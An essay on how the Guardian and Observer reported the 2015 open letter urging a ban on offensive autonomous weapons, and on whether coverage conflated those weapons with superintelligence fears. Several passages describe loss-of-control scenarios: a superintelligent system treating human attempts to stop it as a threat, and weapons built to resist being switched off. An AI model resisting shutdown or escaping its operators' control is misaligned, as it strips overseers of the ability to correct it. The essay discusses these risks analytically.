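# How the Guardian and the Observer covered the July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons

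## What the letter said and what it left out

In July 2015, artificial intelligence researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners and newspapers usually call killer robots, select and engage targets without human intervention. Thousands of people signed the letter, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that also works on existential risk from AI, hosts the text on its website as the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015).

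On the day of the letter's release, The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, noted that Hawking, Musk and Wozniak had all recently warned that AI might endanger mankind. Those earlier warnings concerned superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which might escape human control and cause human extinction. Newspapers therefore had two stories involving the same famous people, one about weapons and one about machines taking over. In 2015 the Guardian and the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, both belonged to Guardian Media Group. Their articles on killer robots could link the weapons to the fear of superintelligence or keep the two apart, and judging which they did starts with the text of the letter.

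### Authors, release and signatures

The letter grew out of a disappointing meeting in Geneva in April 2015, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum where states discuss limits on autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, addressed the meeting as an expert. He recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that he became popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. Supporters of a treaty concluded that they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations".

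The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston. Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, lists him as one of its primary authors. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, helped publish the letter and dealt with the press. He told the magazine the aim was to "help move the UN talks along". FLI checked the signatures, and its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, answered questions about the list. Communications of the ACM and the Guardian reported on the letter on 27 July. Russell and Walsh formally announced it the next day at a press conference at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires.

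Early reports put the number of researchers who had signed at more than 1,000. On 29 July, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. A later, undated tally by Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a ban since 2013, lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. The coalition counted 3,037 researchers by 15 January 2016, according to its update to *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Russell's essay gives totals of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

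In the 2015 counts, AI and robotics researchers made up about one in seven signatories. Most of the famous signatories were not among them, though Communications of the ACM mistakenly counted Musk and Hawking among the "artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics researchers" on the first day. Less familiar signatories are stronger evidence of what the field thought: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his staff, and 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations.

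### The argument, step by step

The letter is 437 words long, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. After defining autonomous weapons, it gives examples of what the definition includes and excludes. The definition includes armed quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, that search for people who meet fixed criteria and kill them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because there "humans make all targeting decisions". The distinction depends on who picks the target, not on how clever the machine is. Russell compares this kind of autonomy to that of a chess program, which a person starts but which then chooses its own moves in positions that nobody has seen before. He says it involves "no evil intent, no self-awareness".

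The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons is less clear than the examples suggest. Walsh admitted to Communications of the ACM that "fire and forget" sounds a lot like autonomy, and explained that the letter defines autonomy loosely on purpose, to give diplomats room to negotiate.

The signatories say that deployment is "feasible within years, not decades", "practically if not legally". By Russell's account, Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were still talking of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He thought that all the parts already existed: quadcopters that could fly in formation through narrow windows, software from self-driving cars that could track a pedestrian, and guns and missiles that drones already carried. None of these requires a breakthrough in machine intelligence. In one respect a weapon is even easier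 to build than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards.

The signatories then briefly mention a familiar trade-off: robots spare the owner's soldiers but make it easier to go to war. The "key question for humanity today", they write, is whether a worldwide race to build AI weapons begins at all. If any major military power pushes ahead, they argue, a race is "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power can mass-produce them cheaply, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories say the weapons will then reach the black market and pass to terrorists, dictators who want a firmer grip on their people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They consider the weapons ideal for assassinations,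 destabilising nations, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

Much of the letter's argument depends on the weapons spreading from armies to warlords, and the only evidence the signatories offer for this is the low cost of the materials. But one signatory, Mark Gubrud, who taught peace and war studies at the University of North Carolina, told Communications of the ACM that the main threat was the superpowers' own stockpiles, and dismissed the danger from small groups.

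The letter leaves out several arguments that campaigners and lawyers were already using. The signatories do not warn that a robot might mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier, the example Human Rights Watch gave Russell when it first wrote to him in 2013. They also do not ask who is responsible for a war crime that a machine commits, or whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill. Russell came to see the campaigners' focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake, because it drew attention away from how these weapons would change war as a whole.

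In the third paragraph, the signatories compare AI researchers with other scientists. Most chemists and biologists, they write, have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons and have broadly supported the treaties against them. Most physicists supported the bans on space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. The signatories say that most AI researchers feel the same way about AI weapons. They also fear that anyone who built them would "tarnish their field" and might set off a public backlash, which could deprive society of the benefits of AI. This concern is partly self-interested, and they do not hide that. Russell had already told the delegates in Geneva that autonomous weapons were hurting AI's reputation, as Communications of the ACM later reported.

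The letter then calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Each qualifier narrows the ban. "Offensive" leaves out systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Walsh made that point in August in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, a reply on The Conversation to a philosopher who opposed a ban. Weapons under "meaningful human control" would also be exempt, but nobody had settled how much control over an attack humans needed to have. A British non-profit had coined the term only in 2013. Heather Roff, a political scientist who was trying to define it, told Popular Science that everyone liked the sound of it and that the open question was "what does it mean?" Russell stressed that the signatories had promised nothing about their own work. In theory, a researcher could sign, argue for the ban,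 and still build AI weapons to defend a country against an attack by a larger enemy.

States have not granted the request. On 21 November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). An earlier draft used the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

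### No superintelligence in the text

The wrongdoers in the letter are all human, and it does not mention superintelligence, machines with aims of their own, human extinction or loss of control to machines.

The letter uses the word "control" twice, first about dictators and their populace, and then in the request itself, in the phrase "beyond meaningful human control." In context, the phrase means that people build the weapon, choose the criteria and send it out, but deliberately give up the decision over each attack. It can also sound like a machine that has broken loose, especially to someone who reads the phrase alone in a headline or a pulled quotation.

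Walsh confirmed part of this in his August reply. "We do not discuss sentient weapons at all," he wrote, and he said the case for a ban did not depend on whether robots ever become sentient. His reply does not quite settle the matter, because sentience and superintelligence are different. A machine could outwit everyone and feel nothing, and FLI itself treats consciousness as irrelevant to the risk. The letter's wording is better evidence, as are some of the people who signed it. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, two pioneers of the technique behind modern AI, had told Popular Science's reporter that they saw the hand-wringing over dangerous AI as largely irrelevant and bad for the field. Both still signed the letter, which they could do without believing in a robot uprising.

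Reporters who linked autonomous weapons to superintelligence had a basis for it in FLI's other work, though not in the text of the July letter. In January 2015 FLI had published an open letter on AI safety in general, which touched on privacy, workplace injury and machines that might wipe out humankind. Musk and Hawking signed both letters. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the research agenda that accompanied the January letter, includes autonomous weapons under law and ethics, with questions about humanitarian law, the definition of autonomy and the chance of "accidental" wars. FLI also funded Roff's study of meaningful human control with a $104,000 grant, out of $10 million that Musk had given for AI safety.

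### Obedient weapons and uncontrollable machines

The signatories describe a danger in which a general or a terrorist chooses whom to kill and the weapon works as designed. Loss of control is nearly the opposite. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines it as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy and pursuing objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. FLI's guide *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of each. The first is an autonomous weapon in the wrong hands, and the second is a superintelligent system that is given an ambitious climate-engineering project, wrecks the ecosystem as a side effect, and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat.

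The two worries share the premises that people hand serious decisions to software and stop approving each one, and that rivalry tempts states or companies to move faster than is safe. An FLI post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, adds secrecy, government involvement and the difficulty of predicting what the systems will do. It presents a treaty on weapons as practice for governing more general AI.

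Superintelligence risk depends on two premises that the weapons in the letter don't require: that somebody builds a machine that outdoes humans at nearly everything, and that its goals differ from those of its builders. *Position: AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) treats autonomous weapons as the nearer problem, one that requires fewer assumptions about future technology. The letter's argument does require a person who wants to kill. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest post in IEEE Spectrum, contrasts the evil machine of the movies with war, a threat that "comes from within us".

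The remedies also differ, and they can conflict. Teaching an AI to always pursue its user's goals would do much to prevent a runaway superintelligence, but it would leave the warlord's quadcopters just as deadly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a real dilemma for advanced AI, since making it obedient may enable catastrophic misuse. The scale of harm differs too. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten the survival of the species, though autonomous weapons might contribute to such a threat.

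Autonomous weapons and loss of control are less separate than Walsh's reply suggests. FLI's guide points out that armies would design these weapons to be very hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them, and that people might then lose control of a war fought with them. This could happen even with quite limited AI. In the scenario the FLI post describes, each side wants its weapons to be unpredictable to the other, the weapons react to one another faster than anyone can step in, and a clash escalates before a human has understood it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* hypothesizes that wars make states more likely to deploy systems they cannot properly control, but concedes that the evidence for this is thinner than for the other dangers it covers. These are reasonable ways to connect killer robots with loss of control, but they need some argument, which a picture of a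 metal skeleton with red eyes does not provide.

The NPR presenter Audie Cornish mentioned both fears but kept them apart when she interviewed Russell on 28 July 2015. She opened with the cliché of the machine that turns on man, then introduced the arms race as a "much more likely problem" (*Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter*, WJCT, 2015). But years later Russell complained that the media still associated autonomous weapons with Terminator-style robots, so the public thought the weapons were science fiction, or that the problem was Skynet, the computer system in the films that becomes conscious and decides to kill everyone.

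## The first news report, 27 July 2015

Samuel Gibbs, a Guardian technology reporter, published *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons* on 27 July 2015, a day before the press conference in Buenos Aires. Michael Rundle of Wired UK, whose *Musk, Hawking warn of 'inevitable' killer robot arms race* appeared the same day, credited the Guardian with the first report.

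Hundreds of other outlets also covered the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles from the weeks up to 25 August, 594 of them in English. This total is slightly too high because some entries cover Hawking's invitation that week to ask him questions about AI on Reddit, a discussion site, instead of the letter.

### What Gibbs took from the letter

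Gibbs's report is short and mostly about weapons. He opens with the number of experts, the arms race and the call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons", the letter's phrase. He then mentions the conference and names Musk, Wozniak, Hawking and Hassabis, the only AI researcher of the four. After that he quotes the signatories' sentence saying that deployment is feasible within years and that some people expect these weapons to change war as much as gunpowder and the nuclear bomb did.

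His paraphrases are looser. Gibbs writes that the signatories think AI could make the battlefield safer for military personnel, but the text on the Future of Life Institute's website has "humans, especially civilians". He also writes that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war and would cause more deaths. The signatories make only the first point, as one of many arguments for and against the weapons. The second may well follow from it, since more wars could mean more deaths, but the signatories do not estimate the effect on deaths.

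Gibbs then likens the coming arms race to the race for the atom bomb. The signatories mention nuclear weapons mainly to contrast their cost and materials with those of AI weapons. He reports this contrast correctly, but adds that AI weapons would be difficult to monitor, which the signatories do not say.

The addition is plausible, since inspectors can look for enriched uranium, while the parts of an armed quadcopter are on sale everywhere. Walsh made a similar point in his article for The Conversation announcing the letter, writing that "a few lines of code" could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. But he expected stigma, not inspectors, to enforce a ban, as with blinding lasers. Doctors still use similar lasers on patients' eyes, yet no arms manufacturer sells the blinding kind. If anything, the difficulty of monitoring is a reason to doubt that a ban would work, so Gibbs attributed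 to the signatories a point that supports their opponents.

Gibbs also joins two of the letter's sentences in reverse order, so that the line about the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" leads into the "key question for humanity", but this doesn't change the meaning. He then quotes Walsh supporting a UN ban like the one on blinding lasers. He ends by noting that Britain opposed a ban at the April meeting in Geneva.

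None of these slips concerns superintelligence. More importantly, Gibbs leaves out the terrorists, dictators and warlords, the people the signatories feared would use these weapons. His readers learn that an arms race would be bad and that the weapons would be everywhere, but learn little about who would use them on whom. The Mirror went to the other extreme with its headline about "racist killer robots" and "vicious ethnic cleansing campaigns". The headline was lurid, but it described a danger the signatories had raised.

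### The three famous remarks

Gibbs mentions superintelligence risk in a single paragraph near the end of his report. He writes that Musk and Hawking have warned that AI is "our biggest existential threat" and that full AI could "spell the end of the human race", but does not make clear which of them said what. He adds that Wozniak had changed his mind and now expected robots to be good for humans, who would live like the "family pet". Gibbs does not say when or where any of the three made these remarks. None of the remarks was about weapons, but someone who has just read several paragraphs on that subject could easily think they were.

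Musk was answering an audience question at MIT on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of its aeronautics and astronautics department. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) gives his answer in full. He began "If I were to guess" and said that the biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. Gibbs's version omits both hedges. Musk was talking about AI that its makers cannot control. He compared developing it to summoning a demon, and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. That August he had recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

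Hawking's remark came from an interview that the BBC published on 2 December 2014. The interviewer had asked about his new speech system, built by Intel, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he thought such primitive AI had proved very useful, but feared a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. His warning is a standard account of superintelligence risk and does not concern military uses of AI.

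The BBC had already paired the two men in that December article, and it too had quoted Musk's remark without the hedges. By July the pairing was nearly eight months old and easy to reuse. Computer Weekly's *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race* added both warnings to its account of the letter, but said when and where each man had spoken.

Wozniak's remark was the newest, made in June 2015 at the Freescale Technology Forum in Austin, Texas. In *Apple's co-founder*, Snyder (2015) reports Wozniak saying that the thought of intelligent machines in charge of everything had scared him at first, but that he "got over" it. He said the machines would be clever enough to know that they had to preserve nature, which includes humans, and would be grateful to people as "the gods originally". Silicon UK has a fuller version of the passage about pets, in which Wozniak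 conceded that it would surprise people if the technology turned on them. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* adds that he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken, on the principle of "do unto others".

Wozniak and Musk disagreed less about the facts than Gibbs's contrast suggests. Both expected machines to surpass people and take charge, but Wozniak thought they would be kind. Musk had also compared people to pets, but as a warning, when he said in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors".

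Wozniak's case is also good evidence that the two subjects are separate. He put the takeover "hundreds of years" away and no longer feared it, yet about a month later he signed a letter that described autonomous weapons as feasible within years. Fear of superintelligence was hardly his reason for signing. Gibbs had the material to make this point, but he presented Wozniak only as the optimist in a debate about AI in general.

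Gibbs's paragraph therefore connects weapons and superintelligence only through the signatories. He does not argue that autonomous weapons would lead to superintelligence, or that armies would lose control of their weapons in the way Hawking feared. The personal connection was real, and he does not exaggerate it. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that two of the centre's co-founders had signed, along with its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell. It was fair for a reporter to mention that people who worried about extinction were prominent among the letter's supporters, but this overlap does not show whether one danger causes the other.

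Some reporters drew inferences that Gibbs did not. The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) opens with Skynet's murderous aims and says that Hawking's support for the letter "comes as little surprise", given what he had already said about AI. It thus treats fear of superintelligence as his reason for signing.

Researchers whom reporters asked for comment shared the confusion. In the Inquirer's *No sci-fi joke*, a story from the news agency AFP, Ricardo Rodriguez of the University of Buenos Aires suggested that the worries could be overstated. He said Hawking believed that "we are closing in on the Apocalypse with robots" and that AI would end up competing with human intelligence. Rodriguez was responding to the December interview, and the letter contains no such prediction.

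### Headline, picture and caption

The Guardian's picture made a stronger link to superintelligence than Gibbs's text did. The report ran with a photograph of a Terminator, the humanoid killing machine that serves Skynet in the films. The photograph illustrated Musk's demon rather than the letter's own example, the armed quadcopter, which a picture of a small drone would have illustrated. Readers saw the Terminator before they reached the paragraph that presents Musk as a prophet of doom.

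The caption is also misleading, though less obviously, because it extends the experts' request to all "military AI development". The signatories asked for much less, and wrote that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways "without creating new tools for killing people". Software that clears mines or finds the wounded would be military AI, but the signatories did not ask for a ban on it. The headline's phrase "warfare AI" is too broad for the same reason. Such broad wording makes the letter look more like a protest against dangerous AI in general, which Musk and Hawking were already known to worry about.

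The order of names in the headline is weaker evidence. Musk, the most outspoken of the three about superintelligence, comes first, but Wozniak, who had stopped worrying, comes before Hawking. Editors who wanted to stress the end of the world would probably have put Hawking ahead of Wozniak. Fame is a likelier explanation, since many other outlets used the same names in various orders. The New York Times named Musk and Hawking, the Independent named Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky, and the Financial Times used "tech leaders".

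The rest of the Guardian's headline was sober compared with others in the campaign's list, and mentioned neither killer robots nor a takeover. Live Science had "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", a CBS station in San Francisco announced that killer robots could "destroy humanity as we know it", and The Register joked that "ROBOTS will KILL US ALL". One American site ran a story by the news agency AP (2015) under a headline about saying no to Skynet, although the story itself was a plain account of an arms race between military powers. Reporters seldom choose the headlines and pictures for their articles, so a careful article can easily end up with frightening ones.

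The Guardian's report also linked to the paper's April editorial on robots as weapons, which contained an argument about the weapons themselves.

### Objections from a signatory and an opponent

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University who had signed the letter, complained about coverage of this kind in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015). She described "endless screen shots" from the third Terminator film and "seemingly obligatory" mentions of Hawking, Musk and Wozniak. She did not single out the Guardian, but its report fits the description.

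Suchman's first objection was that the pictures show the wrong thing. The signatories were worried about a "more mundane progression", in which armies automate one more step of an attack, the decision that a certain kind of person is a legitimate target. She cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who expected autonomous weapons to look like the tanks, battleships and fighter jets that armies already have. She doubted that software could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and asked who would be responsible when it got this wrong. A Terminator distracts from both problems because it identifies its target easily and doesn't make people think about which officer is responsible.

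Suchman also thought the celebrities mattered less than the computer scientists, whom she called "not a group prone to political calls to action". Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* likewise finds the letter significant because the people who know most about AI and robotics signed it. Gibbs's text reflected this better than his headline, which named only three famous men who were not AI researchers. He put the researchers in his first sentence and Hassabis in his second.

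Jerry Kaplan, who taught the ethics of AI at Stanford and opposed the ban, drew a different conclusion from the same pictures. In *Robot Weapons*, a piece for the New York Times, he wrote that the letter "taps into a growing fear" that AI could slip out of humanity's control, and mentioned that much of the online coverage had used stills from the Terminator films (Kaplan, 2015). The stills are poor evidence that the letter tapped into this fear, because editors chose them, not the signatories.

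The mistake also helped Kaplan's case. He went on to argue that weapons with AI would be easier to control than the chemical and biological weapons to which the signatories had compared them, because they could stay within set boundaries and stop on command. His example was a land mine with a cheap camera, which could tell a child from a soldier but would still be covered by the proposed ban. This is a good answer to the fear that the weapons will get out of control, but a much weaker one to the signatories' fear that warlords would buy weapons that work as intended, since a camera that can recognise a uniform can also help to pick out members of an ethnic group.

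But the people behind the letter had themselves mentioned the wider fears. Walsh reminded readers of The Conversation, on the same day as Gibbs's report, that all three celebrities had warned about AI. He made the same joke, that Wozniak "thinks humans will be fine if robots take over the world" because they will become pets. If Walsh thought this was useful background, Gibbs can hardly be blamed for including it. Walsh did keep it to two sentences near the top, and then made his case by discussing blinding lasers and arms manufacturers.

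### Other British reports

The BBC gave superintelligence more space than the Guardian. Its report, *Killer robots*, published on 28 July, includes a photograph of Hawking with a caption saying that he "has warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence". A subsection covers Hawking's Reddit session, his December warning and a video in which Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft who had also signed the letter, asks whether machines might become so clever that "they can't be turned off". Horvitz expected largely positive results. Like the Guardian, the BBC connects superintelligence to the letter through people who signed it. Neither report explains how a machine that resists being turned off relates to a quadcopter.

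Unlike Gibbs, the BBC also obtained statements from the Ministry of Defence, which said there was always a "man in the loop" in British systems, and from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, which gave a similar assurance. Readers could compare these with the letter's phrase about meaningful human control.

Rundle's report for Wired UK blurs the two subjects in a different way. He writes that Musk and others had repeatedly called for limits on "deadly AI", then mentions Musk's gift for AI safety research. Musk's best-known earlier warnings had been about AI in general, but the word "deadly" makes them sound like earlier versions of the weapons letter. Rundle also overstates the nuclear comparison. He claims that the signatories consider AI weapons potentially more dangerous than nuclear bombs, but they had compared only cost and availability. He explains the military side better than Gibbs,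 though, by citing Russell's warning in the journal *Nature* that a very small flying robot could carry a one-gram explosive charge, enough to pierce a skull.

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and thousands of others sign open letter* leaves out the earlier warnings, apart from a hint in its description of FLI as a group that works on "existential risks facing humanity". It compares the proposed weapons with the armed sentry robots on South Korea's border with the North, which detect and track people automatically but need a human operator to fire. The signatories wanted to keep that last step under human control. Both papers had the same famous names to report on the same day, but the Independent also mentions the terrorists and dictators that Gibbs left out of the Guardian's report.

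## The follow-up report and the comment piece, 30 and 31 July 2015

The Guardian published two more pieces about the letter that week. On 30 July it ran *Opposition to autonomous warfare swells to 16,000 signatories* by Alex Hern, a technology reporter. The next day its political science blog ran *A ban on autonomous weapons is easier said than done* by Jessica Bland, who studied future technologies at the innovation charity Nesta, and Jack Stilgoe, a lecturer in science policy at University College London.

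### Hern's report

Judging by its headline, Hern's report focused on the number of signatories, which Tegmark had put at roughly 13,000 the day before. Most signatories were not AI or robotics researchers, so the growing total is better evidence of public feeling than of expert opinion.

The headline is about war and mentions neither robots nor the celebrities in the headline on Gibbs's report. "Autonomous warfare" is a little too broad, like "warfare AI" in the earlier headline, but it is much closer to the letter than some other headlines from those two days in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots survey. The Mountain View Telegraph had "Beware the smart robots planning to take over", and The National in Scotland asked whether to worry about "intelligent AI taking over". The headline alone does not show whom Hern quoted, or whether he repeated Musk's and Hawking's earlier warnings later in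 the article, as Gibbs had.

### Why a ban might be hard

Bland and Stilgoe's title casts doubt on whether a ban would be easy to achieve, not on whether it would be good. They quote the signatories' comparison of AI researchers with chemists and biologists, and their fear of a public backlash against AI. They also quote Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University. Lin's remarks come from Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, which George Dvorsky wrote for the science and science-fiction site io9 on 29 July. Lin sympathised with a ban on moral grounds but found it hard to imagine how one could happen.

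The title and these quotations suggest an argument that the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the signatories' own precedent, are a useful model for AI only if people can separate the weapons from the rest of the research. Lin doubted that they could. "Any AI research could be co-opted into the service of war," he told Gizmodo, and gave self-driving cars and chatbots as examples. If he is right, researchers who refuse to build weapons may still supply the parts, and even people who want a ban will find it hard to write a treaty that distinguishes the forbidden weapons from ordinary software.

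Chemistry has the same problem, since many industrial chemicals can also kill people, but this did not prevent a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on why someone makes or keeps them. The signatories could ask for something similar because they wanted to ban a kind of weapon, not a kind of research. Russell told Communications of the ACM that the request was deliberately worded. Lin's point would count far more against a "total ban on military AI", the demand that the website TechWorm reported in its headline.

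But the comparison with chemistry is limited, because chemical inspectors can count drums and take samples, while an army could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one by changing its software. Lin's point also casts doubt on the signatories' hope that a ban would protect AI's reputation. If a militia built a weapon from software written for delivery drones, the public might well blame AI, even if every researcher had kept away from military work.

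The signatories also claimed that most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons. A critic had complained to MIT Technology Review that the letter was "trying to end the debate", in an article that a blog later reposted as *An open letter* (2019). Russell replied that there had been a debate, but that AI and robotics researchers had been "mostly blissfully ignorant of this issue", perhaps because their professional societies had ignored it. His reply casts some doubt on the signatories' claim, since people who had never thought about the issue could hardly have a settled view on it, although thousands did sign once asked. Support may also have varied between countries. According to a 2 August headline in Want China Times, researchers in China had come under pressure not to sign.

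### What exactly to ban

Moshe Vardi raised the problem of definition more directly in an editorial for Communications of the ACM. He acknowledged that the signatories had asked for something narrower than a ban on all military AI, but called the concept of "autonomous" intrinsically vague. His example was the Terminator, the machine in the Guardian's photograph. It seems to be exactly what the signatories wanted to prevent, but it might not meet a strict reading of the letter's definition, because in the 1984 film Skynet chooses Sarah Connor as the target and sends the Terminator to kill her.

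Russell's later essay in Issues in Science and Technology suggests a way to tell which weapons are autonomous. He says an autonomous weapon's choices depend on what its camera sees, which its operator could not know when sending it out. By this test, a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates is not autonomous, but the Terminator is, because it has only a name and a city to go on and works through the Sarah Connors in the phone book. The test may be too broad, because a heat-seeking missile also responds to things the pilot could not see at launch, and armies have used such missiles for decades.

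Walsh's reply to the philosopher Jai Galliott includes another hard case. One of Galliott's arguments against a ban, as Walsh summarised it, was that no robot can really kill without human intervention. Galliott had made his case in The Conversation's *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), published on the same day as Hern's report. Walsh answered in The Conversation on 14 August with the example of the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas. He wrote that in automatic mode it identifies and kills targets up to four kilometres away, and spares only people who unambiguously raise their hands. The Independent had described the border's sentry robots as needing a human operator to fire. Both descriptions could be correct, since Walsh was describing only one mode. If so, the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one could be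 the position of a switch, which a diplomat or an inspector would find very hard to check.

It is also unclear whether the ban would cover the sentry. Walsh exempted the Phalanx because the signatories had "nothing against defensive weapons". A gun that guards a border is presumably defensive too, even though it shoots people and the Phalanx shoots down missiles. If so, Walsh's own example of a robot that kills without human intervention would remain legal. The same gun, unchanged, would become offensive if a state mounted it on a truck and drove it across the border. This is a serious problem with the letter's wording, and Walsh's reply makes it easier to see.

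Walsh had a better answer to the complaint that such weapons already existed. Britain's Ministry of Defence thought that some autonomy was "probably achievable now", as Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology, so a ban might come too late to be preventive. Walsh considered this irrelevant. Armies had anti-personnel mines long before the Ottawa Treaty banned them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the UN ban of 1998. These cases show that negotiators can ban a weapon that already exists. They are less help in defining autonomous weapons, which are harder to recognise than land mines.

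### Whether a ban would work

A treaty with clear definitions could still fail. Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" do not follow rules, and told anyone who doubted it to ask people who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Evan Ackerman had argued similarly in IEEE Spectrum that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing and that the sensible course was to make them ethical.

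Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Ackerman in the same magazine on 3 August with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. They pointed to the record of earlier bans, as Walsh also did against Galliott in The Conversation. There he listed the bans on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers as successes. He admitted that some states had broken or never ratified the bans on chemical weapons, land mines and cluster munitions, but argued that severe stigma had still limited the use of these weapons.

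This is enough to refute "virtually useless", but it doesn't show that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. A ban that half works still spares people, and there might have been more mine victims without the treaty. But nuclear weapons in orbit are expensive and hard to hide, and few armies have much need to blind people. Autonomous weapons are cheap and, by the signatories' own account, so useful that every significant military power would want them. The land mine ban is probably the closest comparison on Walsh's list, and it is also one of his less successful examples.

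Two of Walsh's arguments are also hard to combine. To show that a ban was urgent, he wrote that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was "practically on the shelves of hardware stores today". A ban could keep these weapons from warlords who depended on arms manufacturers and leaking military stockpiles, because fewer factories would mean fewer weapons for sale. It would do much less against a warlord who could buy the parts at a hardware store. The signatories could reply that a home-made drone is far less dangerous than a million factory-made ones, which seems right. But then the case for a ban depends on preventing mass production by states, and the availability of parts in shops is a reason to expect some attacks even with a ban.

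Walsh's main complaint about Galliott was that he never addressed where an AI arms race would end. He wrote that critics of a ban should explain what endpoint they propose instead. He also listed supporters of a ban whom Galliott had not accounted for, including the ambassadors of Germany and Japan, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the editorial pages of the Financial Times. His argument is a fair challenge to someone who welcomes the weapons, but it has much less force against Bland and Stilgoe's title, because a person can fear the arms race and respect everyone on Walsh's list while still doubting that a treaty would be easy to write or enforce.

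The authors continued the argument on the website KurzweilAI, where they answered Sam Wallace, a former US army officer who had called their proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) thanked him for publishing his arguments so that people could discuss them openly.

### The superintelligence passage in Lin's interview

Bland and Stilgoe found Lin's remarks in a Gizmodo article by Dvorsky, who had signed the letter. Unlike them, Dvorsky ties the letter to machines more intelligent than people. Near the end of his article, he interprets the phrase "beyond meaningful human control" in a way that the letter's text does not require. Once machines become more intelligent than people, he writes, humans will have to "sit on the sidelines" while one AI system tries to outwit a rival, and nobody could then predict whether the outcome would serve human interests,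 or even those of the countries that owned the machines. Dvorsky claims that this is exactly the kind of arms race the signatories wanted to avoid.

He could say so for himself but not for all the others, since LeCun and Bengio, for example, did not share the worry about dangerous AI. Part of Dvorsky's scenario, machines that fight too fast for people to follow, does not require superintelligence.

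Dvorsky's article shows that Bland and Stilgoe could easily have brought superintelligence into the Guardian by quoting a signatory. They didn't need to, because the problem Lin described arises with ordinary software. Walsh was more hopeful than they were about a ban, but he was thinking of the same sort of machine. He agreed in The Conversation that a sentient Terminator would be a very bad thing, then added that "even stupid AI in killer robots" would be too.

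## Killer robots in the two papers before and after the letter

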